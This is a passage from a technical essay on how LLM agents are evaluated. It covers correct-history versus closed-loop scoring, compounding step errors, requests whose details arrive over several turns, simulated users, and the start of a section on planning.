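Correct-history scoring always meets the fixed-input condition, but it gives the model a history that the model might never have produced. After a mistake, the next score measures what the model would do if someone else had corrected the mistake. Laskar and colleagues note that the 2025 CONFETTI paper, which presents a test of tool calls in conversation, also warns that correct earlier steps could "artificially inflate" scores on later ones, because a model can pick up the pattern from those examples.

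### One refund scored both ways

Suppose the customer with the double charge gives order number 881. In the reference run, the agent looks up the charges for order 881, refunds the second one and tells the customer. The model under test swaps two digits and looks up order 818, which does not exist.

| Step | Correct-history scoring | Closed loop, agent gives up | Closed loop, agent recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
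| 1 | Looks up 818 (wrong) | Looks up 818, finds nothing | Looks up 818, finds nothing |
| 2 | Receives both charges, refunds the second (right) | Tells the customer there was no double charge | Rereads the message, looks up 881 |
| 3 | Receives the confirmation, tells the customer (right) | – | Refunds the second charge |
| 4 | – | – | Tells the customer |
| Result | 2 of 3 steps right | No refund | Refund |

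Under correct-history scoring, the agent that gives up and the agent that recovers both score two out of three, because neither receives the empty search result. In a closed-loop run, the first leaves the customer without the money and the second finishes the job one step late, so a score of two out of three doesn't describe either run well.

A tester therefore has to know how a mistake affects later steps to interpret what a step score means for a whole task.

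### What small error rates do over many steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out the simplest case. They assume that every step succeeds with the same probability p, that steps are independent, and that any mistake ruins the task. The probability of getting through T steps is then p multiplied by itself T times:

$$P(\text{success over } T \text{ steps}) = p^{T}$$

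To find the length H at which the success rate has dropped to s, set p to the power H equal to s and take logarithms of both sides:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Length at 80% success | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 4 steps | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 22 steps | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 223 steps | 693 steps |

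When the per-step accuracy p is close to 1, the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Improving p from 98% to 99% raises that length from 34 steps to 69, even though the gain looks minor in a results table. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that progress on short tests can appear to slow while the length of tasks models can finish keeps growing exponentially.

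On these assumptions, step accuracy matters a great deal, but it is hard to measure precisely enough. A test with 1,000 items that finds an accuracy of 99% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. An accuracy one standard error lower gives a length of 53 steps, and one standard error higher gives 99. Errors in the reference answers are a bigger problem than sampling error. With as many doubtful labels as the IMDB film reviews have, a test could not distinguish a model at 99% from one at 99.9%, even though their lengths differ by a factor of ten.

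The assumption that any mistake ruins the task is often too pessimistic. Suppose an agent notices and repairs a share c of its own mistakes. Only the others do lasting damage, so the accuracy that counts is

$$p' = 1 - (1 - p)(1 - c)$$

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right (p) and repairs 90% of its mistakes (c) has an effective accuracy of 99.5% per step. Ignoring the extra steps that repairs take, this raises the task length at which it succeeds half the time from 14 steps to 138. Correct-history scoring can estimate p but not c, because the model never has a mistake of its own to repair.

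The assumption of independence can be too optimistic. If one mistake makes the next more likely, long runs will fail more often than the formula predicts.

### When one mistake leads to the next

Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert, faced this problem before language models existed. For example, a program might learn to steer a racing kart from recordings of a good player. The player stays near the middle of the track, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do at the edge. If the program steers slightly wrong and drifts outwards, it has little training for its new position, so its next move is more likely to be wrong too.

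Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Their bound on the learner's extra cost, compared with the expert, grows with the square of the length of the task. A simple worst case shows where the square comes from. Let e be the learner's error rate in situations that the expert would have reached. Suppose that after its first mistake, at step t, the learner gets every remaining step wrong. That is T − t + 1 wrong steps. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most e, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

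$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e\,(T - t + 1) = e\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

which is of order eT².

With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, scoring from the expert's situations would find one mistake per run on average. If the learner acts for itself and never recovers, the expected number of wrong steps is about 37. (The bound gives 50.5, because it ignores the chance that an earlier mistake has already happened.)

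Recovery removes the square. If the learner always gets back to a familiar situation within k steps, a mistake spoils at most k steps, and the expected total is at most

$$e\,k\,T$$

which grows in proportion to T. With k = 3, the same learner would have about three wrong steps in a hundred. An accuracy of 99% from a correct history is therefore compatible with three wrong steps or with 37. The difference lies in how the learner behaves after a mistake, which the expert's record doesn't cover.

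Ross and Bagnell proposed training the learner over several rounds, gradually passing control from the expert to the learner so that it also learns from situations its own actions create. This improved performance in two video games, a kart racer and *Mario Bros.* The same reasoning applies to testing. A score from situations the expert reached measures performance in those situations, but the learner may spend much of its time in others.

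### Planted errors in the history

The quadratic bound describes what can happen, but only an experiment can show whether language models behave this way. Sinha and colleagues designed a task simple enough that failures could not come from poor planning or missing knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each message then contains one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total.

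The study used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first message. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 messages in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per message, it would have taken 69 messages to reach that point. Reaching it within 15 corresponds to a constant accuracy of about 95.5%, well below its accuracy at the start.

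Accuracy dropped as the runs went on. The researchers counted a reply as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so carrying a wrong total forward does not explain the drop. In separate tests, models could look up numbers for message after message, or add pairs of numbers, with hardly any mistakes, but they had trouble keeping a running total while doing both.

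The decline had two possible causes. The history gets longer with every message, and models often do worse with long inputs. The history also accumulates the model's own mistakes. To separate the two causes, the researchers wrote artificial histories with a controlled share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at the hundredth message.

Even with an error-free history, many models were less accurate at message 100 than at message 1, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Accuracy at message 100 fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Larger models lost less accuracy with length. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at message 100 when the history was clean, but they too became less accurate when it contained errors. The paper calls this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggests that it comes from training models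 to continue a text in the most likely way, since the most likely continuation of a history full of mistakes is another mistake.

The clean-history condition in this experiment applies correct-history scoring to the hundredth step. It overestimated how well these models would perform after making their own mistakes, and the overestimate grew with the number of mistakes.

When the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, however, they were about as accurate at message 100 with every earlier total wrong as with every one right. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning models for reaching the right result, which may weaken their tendency to continue the pattern of earlier answers. The record also leaves out their reasoning from earlier messages, so they work on each new message more independently. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found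 that it did not refer back to earlier answers.

Two other remedies worked less well. Keeping only the most recent messages in the record helped, but this is possible only because the last total contains everything the next reply needs. Few agents could safely work without the beginning of their task. Telling the model to recheck its earlier total before continuing had mixed results. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but their longer replies filled the context window sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

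Reasoning also let models complete longer tasks in a single reply. The researchers gave each model longer and longer lists of words to add up and recorded the longest it could handle with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even the largest open models failed beyond six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176 (all four models are from 2025). If mistakes are independent, GPT-5's result implies an accuracy of about 99.99% per word.

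Adding numbers differs greatly from agents' usual work, where many different actions may be reasonable at each step. Sinha and colleagues checked whether self-conditioning also occurs in that work by examining failed runs that other researchers had annotated with the reasons for failure. They judged that agents repeating or building on their own earlier mistakes accounted for roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. These figures are rough because they depend on interpreting other researchers' notes, and Sinha and colleagues warn that whether a step in such a task is correct is a matter of judgement.

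### How far current agents get

Current agents do long tasks, although people have often taken the formula p to the power T as a reason to doubt that language models ever could. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, runs agents on whole tasks, mostly in software, and compares the results with the time human experts need. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in expert time, at which it expects an agent to succeed half the time.

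*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at around 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

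The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual figures. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its margins of error were very wide, and that only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, with the rest estimated. ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons in a reanalysis published on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

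A horizon in hours does not convert directly into a number of steps, but suppose an agent needs 1,000 steps for a 27-hour task. To succeed half the time without recovering from any mistakes, it would have to get 99.93% of its steps right. It seems more likely that agents make more mistakes than that and correct them. Software is well suited to this because an agent can run its program, read the error message and try again.

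Agents have therefore done long tasks despite compounding errors. These errors still make it hard to predict from step accuracy alone how long a task an agent can finish, because that depends heavily on how well the agent recovers from mistakes.

### Better steps, unfinished workflows

Laskar and colleagues compared correct-history scoring with closed-loop runs on the same conversations. They work at Dialpad, which sells software for business calls and customer support, and asked whether training that improves a model's steps also helps it finish its work. (Their paper uses "turn" for a single decision by the model, which is a step in the terms used here.)

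Their material covers 130 customer-support workflows, each with a company policy, a set of tools and one or more customer goals. Two copies of GPT-5 played the customer and the support agent and produced 1,800 conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked the conversations for missing steps, contradictions and policy breaches, and 1,027 passed both checks. The researchers kept 84 of these for testing. The 84 conversations contain 542 decisions, made up of 376 messages and 166 tool calls. Each conversation has 2 to 18 decisions, with a median of 6.

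The study tested four small open models, Qwen3 with 4 and 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion, before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is extra training on examples of the task, here the individual steps of the other conversations. Five measures ran from the wording of single messages to the success of whole workflows:

- ROUGE-1 between the model's message and the reference message, from a correct history.
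- A yes-or-no verdict from Gemini 2.5 Pro on each step, also from a correct history. The judge could accept other wordings and equivalent actions.
- Exact match of the tool call, including the function's name and all its arguments, after tidying the format.
- A closed-loop replay, in which the model continued from its own earlier steps. A correct call returned the recorded result. An incorrect one returned an error, and the model could retry up to twice. The run counted as complete if the model reached the end with no unresolved tool errors.
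- Gemini's verdict on the whole replay, which required that the customer's goal was met without tool errors or breaches of policy.

| Measure | Four models, before | Four models, after | Qwen3-14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, messages | 24.8 | 49.2 | 50.5 |
| Judged success, all steps | 28.5% | 47.7% | 54.6% |
| Judged success, messages only | 33.2% | 58.4% | 64.4% |
| Judged success, tool calls only | 17.8% | 23.7% | 32.5% |
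| Exact tool calls | 3.5% | 8.5% | 18.1% |
| Tool workflows completed | 0 of 308 runs | 11 of 308 runs | 8 of 77 |
| Tool workflows that the judge passed | 0 of 308 runs | 0 of 308 runs | 0 of 77 |

Fine-tuning clearly improved the step scores. ROUGE-1 doubled, and judged success rose for every model. But Qwen3-14B completed only 8 of the 77 test workflows that needed tools, Qwen3-4B completed 3, and the two Gemma models completed none. The judge of whole workflows passed no runs, because a model can make its tool calls successfully and still leave out information, misuse a result or break the policy.

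Averaging explains part of this. Messages make up 69% of the decisions, so better messages raise the overall score even if tool use stays poor. The clearest example is Gemma 3 4B. After fine-tuning, its judged success over all steps rose from 20.1% to 41.1%, while its rate of exact matches with the reference tool calls fell from 3.0% to zero. Anyone who looked only at the overall score would have chosen the fine-tuned version, even for a job that depends on tool calls.

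Laskar and colleagues attribute the gap between step scores and completed workflows to the correct history, which restores the right state before each decision and so stops early errors from spreading. This is plausible, but their figures don't separate that effect from weak tool use. The 77 workflows contain 166 reference tool calls, a little over two each. Qwen3-14B made 18.1% of its calls exactly right even with a correct history. At that rate, it would get two calls in a row right about 3% of the time, even if early errors didn't affect later calls. It completed 10.4% of the workflows, presumably helped by the retries. Weak tool use is enough to explain most of the failures, regardless of how much the model's own history contributed. A cleaner test would apply the same scoring rule to the same steps from both histories, as the planted-error experiment did.

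The closed-loop replay also had faults. It accepted only the exact reference call, so a model that took another valid route got an error. The customer's lines were recorded and did not change in response to what the model wrote. If the model asked for a date of birth where the recorded agent had asked for an order number, it received the order number. The input therefore depended only partly on the model's own actions, and the mismatch could lead to errors even when the model's earlier steps were correct.

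The researchers also did not run a strong model through the replay, so it is unclear how many workflows any model could complete under its rules. The paper reports no comparison between the whole-workflow judge's verdicts and those of people, and a judge that rejects every run provides no evidence that it would recognise a good one. Because the study used small models and one company's private data, its near-zero completion rates don't show what current frontier agents can do in customer support. The study does show that a large, consistent gain in step scores can come with almost no gain in completed workflows.

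### Between a recording and a live run

Closed-loop runs need a working environment, cost more than replaying a recording, and can do damage if the environment is real. Several groups have therefore tried to make scores from recordings more realistic.

Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, combined recorded history with the model's own to evaluate agents that operate phone apps by reading screenshots and then tapping, scrolling or typing. In the usual offline test, the model's history consists of recorded actions and screenshots. This history has no errors, and it lacks the model's own reasoning from earlier steps, which the model would have in real use. Their method, semi-online evaluation, adds the model's own action and reasoning to the history if the action matches the reference, and the recorded action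 if it doesn't.

Scores rose for all eight models in the main comparison, by between 0.05 and 3.7 percentage points. For one of them, GUI-Owl-7B, accuracy also rose steadily with the share of the history that came from the model itself, and the most recent steps mattered most. Correct-history scoring can therefore overstate a model's ability by removing its earlier mistakes, or understate it by making the model continue from a history it did not write.

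The study then compared both kinds of step score with success on AndroidWorld, where agents carry out tasks on a live Android system. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Live success | Steps right, correct history | Steps right, semi-online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.0 | 56.7 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 47.6 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 52.0 | 54.5 | 57.7 |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 65.9 | 74.1 | 76.2 |
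| GUI-Owl-7B | 66.4 | 65.5 | 67.4 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 67.0 | 71.0 | 71.7 |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B got slightly more steps right from a correct history than Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking did, but the second model finished four times as many live tasks. Semi-online scoring puts these two in the right order. The rank correlation with live success rises from 0.66 to 0.77, and that one swap accounts for the whole increase, so six models are too few to show that the method is generally better. The live tasks also differ from the recorded ones, which means that history is only one possible reason for the mismatch. (How well step scores predict agents' results across larger sets of models is a separate question.)

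Semi-online scoring also doesn't test whether an agent can recover from its mistakes. In the refund example, it would replace the search for order 818 with the correct search, just as correct-history scoring does. Qu and colleagues describe their method as a step-level approximation that does not replace live evaluation.

Off-policy evaluation is more ambitious. It tries to estimate how a new agent would do over whole runs, using only records of runs by an older agent. The classic technique is importance weighting. The tester averages the results of the old runs, but gives more weight to runs that the new agent would have been more likely to produce. For a trajectory of T steps, the weight is

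$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{P_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{P_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

The environment's responses drop out of the formula because the environment reacts the same way to a given action, whichever agent takes it. This makes the method attractive, since the tester doesn't need to know how the environment works.

The weight multiplies the ratios from every step, so it can become extreme over a long run. If the new agent is twice as likely as the old one to take each recorded step, the weight after 20 steps is about a million. A few runs then determine almost the whole estimate. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured weights that spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude on four agent benchmarks. If the old agent never took a step that the new one would take, weighting cannot recover the result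 of that step.

One approach trains a neural network on old records to simulate how the environment tends to respond. The simulator generates a response to each of the new agent's actions, and another component estimates the reward. The agent continues from its own steps, as in a closed-loop run, but no tool call reaches a real system.

To test whether the simulator ranks agents correctly, the researchers made five versions of each agent by replacing 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of its actions with random ones, and ran every version in both the simulator and the real benchmarks. Over six comparisons, the rank correlation between simulated and real results averaged 0.82 and was always positive. Plain importance weighting averaged −0.61, so it tended to rank the worse versions higher.

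An agent that acts at random half the time should be easy to tell from one that never does, but choosing between two good agents is much harder. Five of the six comparisons also rest on only five versions each. For one ALFWorld agent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.91 to 1.00, nearly the full possible range. The correlation concerns only the order of the agents, so a simulated success rate of 60% need not mean that the agent would succeed 60% of the time in live runs. Errors in the simulated responses can also build up from step to step, so the test itself has the same compounding problem. Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest using the simulator to rank a large number of agents, then using a small number of live runs to test the highest-ranked ones and those that the simulator can't separate.

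## Complete input: requests whose details arrive over several turns

In a closed-loop run, the model's own steps and the user both shape what the model reads next. The user may begin with an incomplete request and supply the rest later, which benchmark writers avoid by putting every detail in the prompt.

A long conversation can still meet the complete-input condition. If a user asks for a translation of one paragraph and then of the next, each message contains everything the model needs, and a tester can score each translation against its own reference. It is different if the user asks for a restaurant in New York and mentions only after the first suggestion that they are vegan. No reference answer can fairly score the first reply, because the request is unfinished, and that reply stays in the history when the missing detail arrives. (An agent should look up other missing facts, such as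 opening hours, with its tools, which is a matter of planning.)

### The same instruction, whole and in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave models the same instructions all at once and bit by bit to measure how much incomplete requests hurt performance. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks that already had a way to score answers, and split each instruction into pieces.

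One of them is a school maths problem. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. Eight melt per hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. The split version has five pieces:

1. How long will it be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 in total.
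5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

A model that responds after the fourth piece will probably answer 3 hours. That answer follows from the details given so far but is wrong for the full problem, so the model has to abandon it after receiving the detail about the melting.

A second model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It always starts with the first piece, then picks whichever remaining piece fits the conversation and rephrases it, revealing at most one per turn. The model under test isn't told that more details are coming. It can ask a question, discuss the problem or attempt an answer. The software scores every attempt, and the conversation ends when one is correct or the pieces run out. The model can therefore make several attempts, an advantage it doesn't have in the single-turn test.

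A lower score in the conversation could have a dull explanation, which is that splitting and rewording the instruction lost information or made it harder to read. Laban and colleagues therefore added a control condition that puts all the pieces into one prompt as a list. The list has the wording of the pieces but leaves nothing out. On average, models kept 95.1% of their original score with the list, so rewording explains little of what happened in the conversations. (This is partly by design, because the researchers had discarded instructions whose list version scored below 80% of the original in a trial.)

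The main experiment covered 15 models and six tasks: Python code, database queries, API calls, maths, captions for tables, and summaries of document collections. Ten runs per instruction and condition produced more than 200,000 conversations. Scores were 39% lower on average when the details arrived over several turns than when the model received the full instruction at once, and every model scored lower on every task. GPT-4.1, one of the best models in the study, fell from 91.7% to 70.7% on maths and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

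### Lost aptitude and lost reliability

Repeated runs let the researchers ask whether the models had become unable to do the tasks or just less consistent. If S is the set of scores from ten runs of one instruction, they define aptitude A and unreliability U as

$$A = P_{90}(S), \qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

where the two terms are the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude is roughly a model's score on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs. From full instructions to conversations, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. The typical gap between the best and worst runs of one instruction was 50 points.

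These definitions make the loss sound milder than it is. In four of the six tasks, an answer is either right or wrong, so an instruction that the model solves in two to eight of its ten runs scores 100 for both aptitude and unreliability. If the model drops from ten successes to three, its aptitude stays at 100, though it now fails most of the time. The result means the models could usually still find the answer on some runs.

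Conversation by itself did not cause the drop. The researchers checked this by having GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate ten-sentence German documents, with two more sentences provided each turn. Neither model's BLEU score fell. New sentences extend a translation without changing what the model has already translated, whereas the melting snowballs change the whole answer. BLEU is a weak test of how well sentences fit together, so it could have missed small losses.

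Scores seem to fall because models answer too early. In maths and code conversations, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and some instructions may both be harder and invite early guesses.

In a further condition, which gives better evidence, the simulated user gave the last piece of the request and then restated every piece in one message, and the model tried again. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6. When it received the same list in a new conversation, it scored 90.9. The model had complete information both times, so the 14-point difference must come from the earlier conversation, including the model's own premature answers. Errors planted in the history had a similar effect in Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment.

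### Users who change their minds

The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested newer ones and gave the simulated user more ways to behave. Besides adding a detail, the user can revise one (New York becomes Brooklyn) or switch to a related task (from finding a restaurant to booking a table). Every conversation ends with the original benchmark request fully stated, so the benchmark's own check can score the final answer. The results for GPT 5.5, in per cent, come from conversations with two changes of each kind listed:

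| | Maths | Database queries | Search | Fixing software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request at once | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Details added | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Details revised | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Task switched | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

GPT 5.5 lost only three points on maths when the details arrived over several turns, while GPT-4.1 lost 21 on problems from the same benchmark, GSM8K. Some of this difference is probably real progress. The newer test also spreads the details over only three turns, which makes it easier, though it is stricter in counting only the last answer.

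Search is the exception, with a drop of 19 points, though the size of that drop is uncertain. There were only 100 search questions, and GPT 5.5 did better with all three kinds of change than with added details alone, which is hard to explain if added details hurt its score. The longer conversations also allowed more searches, because the limit of 50 applied to each turn.

Switching tasks caused most of the drop in performance on maths and database queries. After each turn of the maths conversations, the researchers asked GPT 5.1 what the user currently wanted. Its answers were 98% correct after two added details and 82% correct after two switches, so part of the problem is that the model loses track of the request.

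Some of the worst scores in the study come from the harness, which limits tool calls per turn. GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to 0% on software tasks when all three kinds of change were present. It kept using up its limit of 100 calls per turn, and fewer than 4% of those calls ran or changed code. Two other models got a limit of 200 because they tended to run out. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only two points on the same tasks, which is one task out of 50.

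Training can also reduce the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model to respond in a split conversation as it already does to the full instruction. It largely closed the gap on the tasks of Laban and colleagues, although those tasks have only about 100 instructions each. (Li and colleagues, who repeated the original comparison on newer models in 2026, matter more for the question of how to find the cause of a failure.)

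### When rewording is the problem

The list control matters more when a model works with a search system. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. They split 750 questions that each require several facts across multiple turns, and ran 1.5 million conversations with ten models, using seven search methods and a condition without search. When the software searched with all the user's messages so far, the F1 score between answer and reference fell by an average of 5.1 points, or 11.7%.

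The control divides this loss into two parts. The drop in score from the original question to the list is due to rewording, and the drop from the list to the conversation is due to spreading the pieces over several turns. A negative number means the score rose.

| Search method | Total loss in F1 points | From rewording | From spreading over turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches words | 6.5 | 11.7 | −5.2 |
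| Dense, which compares embeddings | 6.0 | 7.2 | −1.2 |
| HippoRAG, which first extracts names from the question | 4.8 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| No search | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Rewording accounts for all of BM25's 6.5-point loss. BM25 found fewer of the right passages with the new wording, and the extra searches in later turns recovered some of them. Without the list, the loss would look like a failure to cope with conversation. With HippoRAG, most of the loss comes from the conversation. A developer would need to fix the search query with BM25 and the model's use of the evidence with HippoRAG.

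One model, Gemma-4-31B, scored only 0.7 F1 points lower on average in the conversations than on single-turn questions. Llama-3.3-70B scored 5.1 points higher than Gemma on full questions but about the same in the conversations. Gemma's result is less solid than it looks, because its unreliability nearly doubled and each conversation is scored by the best of the model's answers, which favours a model that guesses several times.

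### ToolTurns: three requests in a row

Unlike these experiments, *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) has a user whose later requests depend on what an agent found with its tools. The test has 2,620 problems and 1,827 tools. Each conversation starts with a vague request. A simulated user then writes two follow-ups in response to the conversation so far. An LLM judge decides for each request whether the agent fully met the user's need. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with people's (a kappa of 0.68).

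In one problem, the user asks when "a big game" is, without saying that they mean a Lakers basketball game in October. Gemma 4 asked which game the user meant, then passed all three requests. GPT-4o-mini guessed and gave the date of a different game.

Of the nine agents, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on both main measures. It resolved 69.6% of requests but completed all three in only 39.8% of conversations. Most of that difference is arithmetic. If success on each request were independent of the others, the expected share of complete conversations would be

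$$0.696^3 \approx 0.34$$

Multiplying its separate success rates for the first, second and third requests (74.7%, 65.4% and 68.6%) also gives about 34%. The actual share of conversations in which all three requests succeeded is about six points higher, so successes and failures tend to cluster in the same conversations. The clustering is modest, because the share could have been as high as 65.4% if the successes had overlapped as much as possible.

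Gholami and colleagues suggest that some problems are harder than others, or that an agent that finds the right tool early keeps succeeding. An early mistake that spoils later requests would produce the same pattern, so we cannot distinguish between these explanations from the totals alone.

All nine agents scored lower on both follow-ups than on the first request, with drops of 2 to 16 points by the third request. Part of the drop may be due to the judge, which receives only the record of the current request. In one conversation, Gemma 4 repeated a wallet balance that it had looked up for the previous request, and the judge marked the figures as fabricated. ToolTurns also has no version in which the user states the whole request at the start, so its scores can't be used to measure how much leaving out details at first lowers performance.

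The simulated user is Qwen3-32B, an open model. It has the withheld details and gives them when the agent asks. It sees only the messages, not the tool calls. A checker looks for eleven kinds of fault in each message the simulated user drafts, such as repeating a request or ignoring what the agent said, and a fixer rewrites the messages that fail. In a trial with 1,272 drafts, the checker flagged 43%, most often for reusing the same sentence pattern. The fixer rewrote 536 messages, which reduced their total faults from 335 to 197, as counted by a separate set of fixed rules. In a blind human comparison of 120 pairs, the new version was preferred 63% of the time.

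Faults still got through. In the basketball problem, after GPT-4o-mini failed to find a date, the simulated user said it had checked the Lakers' website and gave a date and an opponent that appeared nowhere in the conversation. The remaining requests were about this invented game.

### Simulated users and real ones

All these results depend on simulated users, so a low score could reflect the simulator as much as the agent. A simulator can fail to follow its instructions, or it can follow them and still behave unlike a person.

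In carefully built tests, simulated users seem to make few serious errors in following their instructions. Laban and colleagues inspected 200 conversations and found simulator errors that counted against the model in fewer than 2%. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of agents that may need to consult the user, 4 of 312 simulated replies were wrong. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a customer-service test, 4 of 194 conversations contained an error by the simulated user that could make success impossible. Simulators can go wrong in more ways on longer tasks. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) lists several, including trying to repeat a booking that the agent has already confirmed and ending the conversation before all the tasks are done.

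A bigger problem is that simulated users behave differently from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in τ-bench, in which an agent handles shop orders and flight bookings. The simulated customers were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while people compared with other people scored 92.7.

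Simulated users do not always make a test easier. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks so that a GPT-4o agent's success with a simulated customer ranged evenly from 0% to 100%. The average was therefore 50%, close to the 45.2% the agent achieved with people in the United States, but the gaps were larger at particular success levels. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and on tasks with 60% simulated success, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. Chance explains some of this, since the simulated success rates come from five runs per task, and an agent that fails all five partly through bad luck will do better when it tries the task again with any customer.

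The choice of simulator also affects the score. The same agent scored between 67.0% and 75.9% over all 115 shop tasks, depending on which model played the customer. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), agents succeeded 61% of the time with people and 40% with a simulated user based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Excluding failures caused by the user or the test environment raised both figures but left a gap of 22 points, so the simulator's outright errors don't account for the difference.

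Laban and colleagues reply that their simulated user is easier for models to deal with than a real one. It states the goal in its first message, always provides every detail by the end, and never misunderstands the model or gives up in frustration. They therefore think models probably get lost more often with real users than in their experiment.

That is plausible for conversations in which the user does leave something out, but the paper's simulated user gives only one detail per turn, even if the model asks for three. Real users sometimes give everything at once. In work by Chang and colleagues that the paper cites, people given complete questions to ask a chatbot in their own words included all the information 34% of the time. Splitting the instruction into fewer pieces made little difference, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with only two. The average loss in real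 use therefore depends heavily on how often people leave details out, which a simulation cannot measure. The comparison between the list and the conversation doesn't require that estimate, because both contain the same information. A test that supplies all of it in the first prompt cannot detect the loss.

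## Planning: deciding what to find out and when to act

A user can later supply a detail they left out, but they may not know everything the task depends on. A customer who wants a refund usually can't say whether the shop's policy covers it or whether someone has already refunded the charge. Those facts are in databases and documents, and the agent has to decide which of them it needs and when it has found enough to act.

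Planning means choosing steps, ordering them, and revising them as results arrive. Execution means carrying out a step correctly, for example by calling the refund function with the right charge number. Writing a plan is different from both, because an agent can list sensible steps and then ignore them, or plan well without writing a list.

Tests of planning often leave out revising the plan. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) describes planning as breaking a problem into subtasks and finding a path to a solution. It treats adjusting to feedback as a separate ability, self-reflection, which has no standard benchmark.

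### One reference plan, four valid orders

Suppose the customer gives the number of the duplicate charge, and the agent has five things to do:

- A: check that the charge is a duplicate
- B: check that the shop's policy allows a refund
- C: refund the charge
- D: email the refund number to the customer
- E: add the refund number to the order's record

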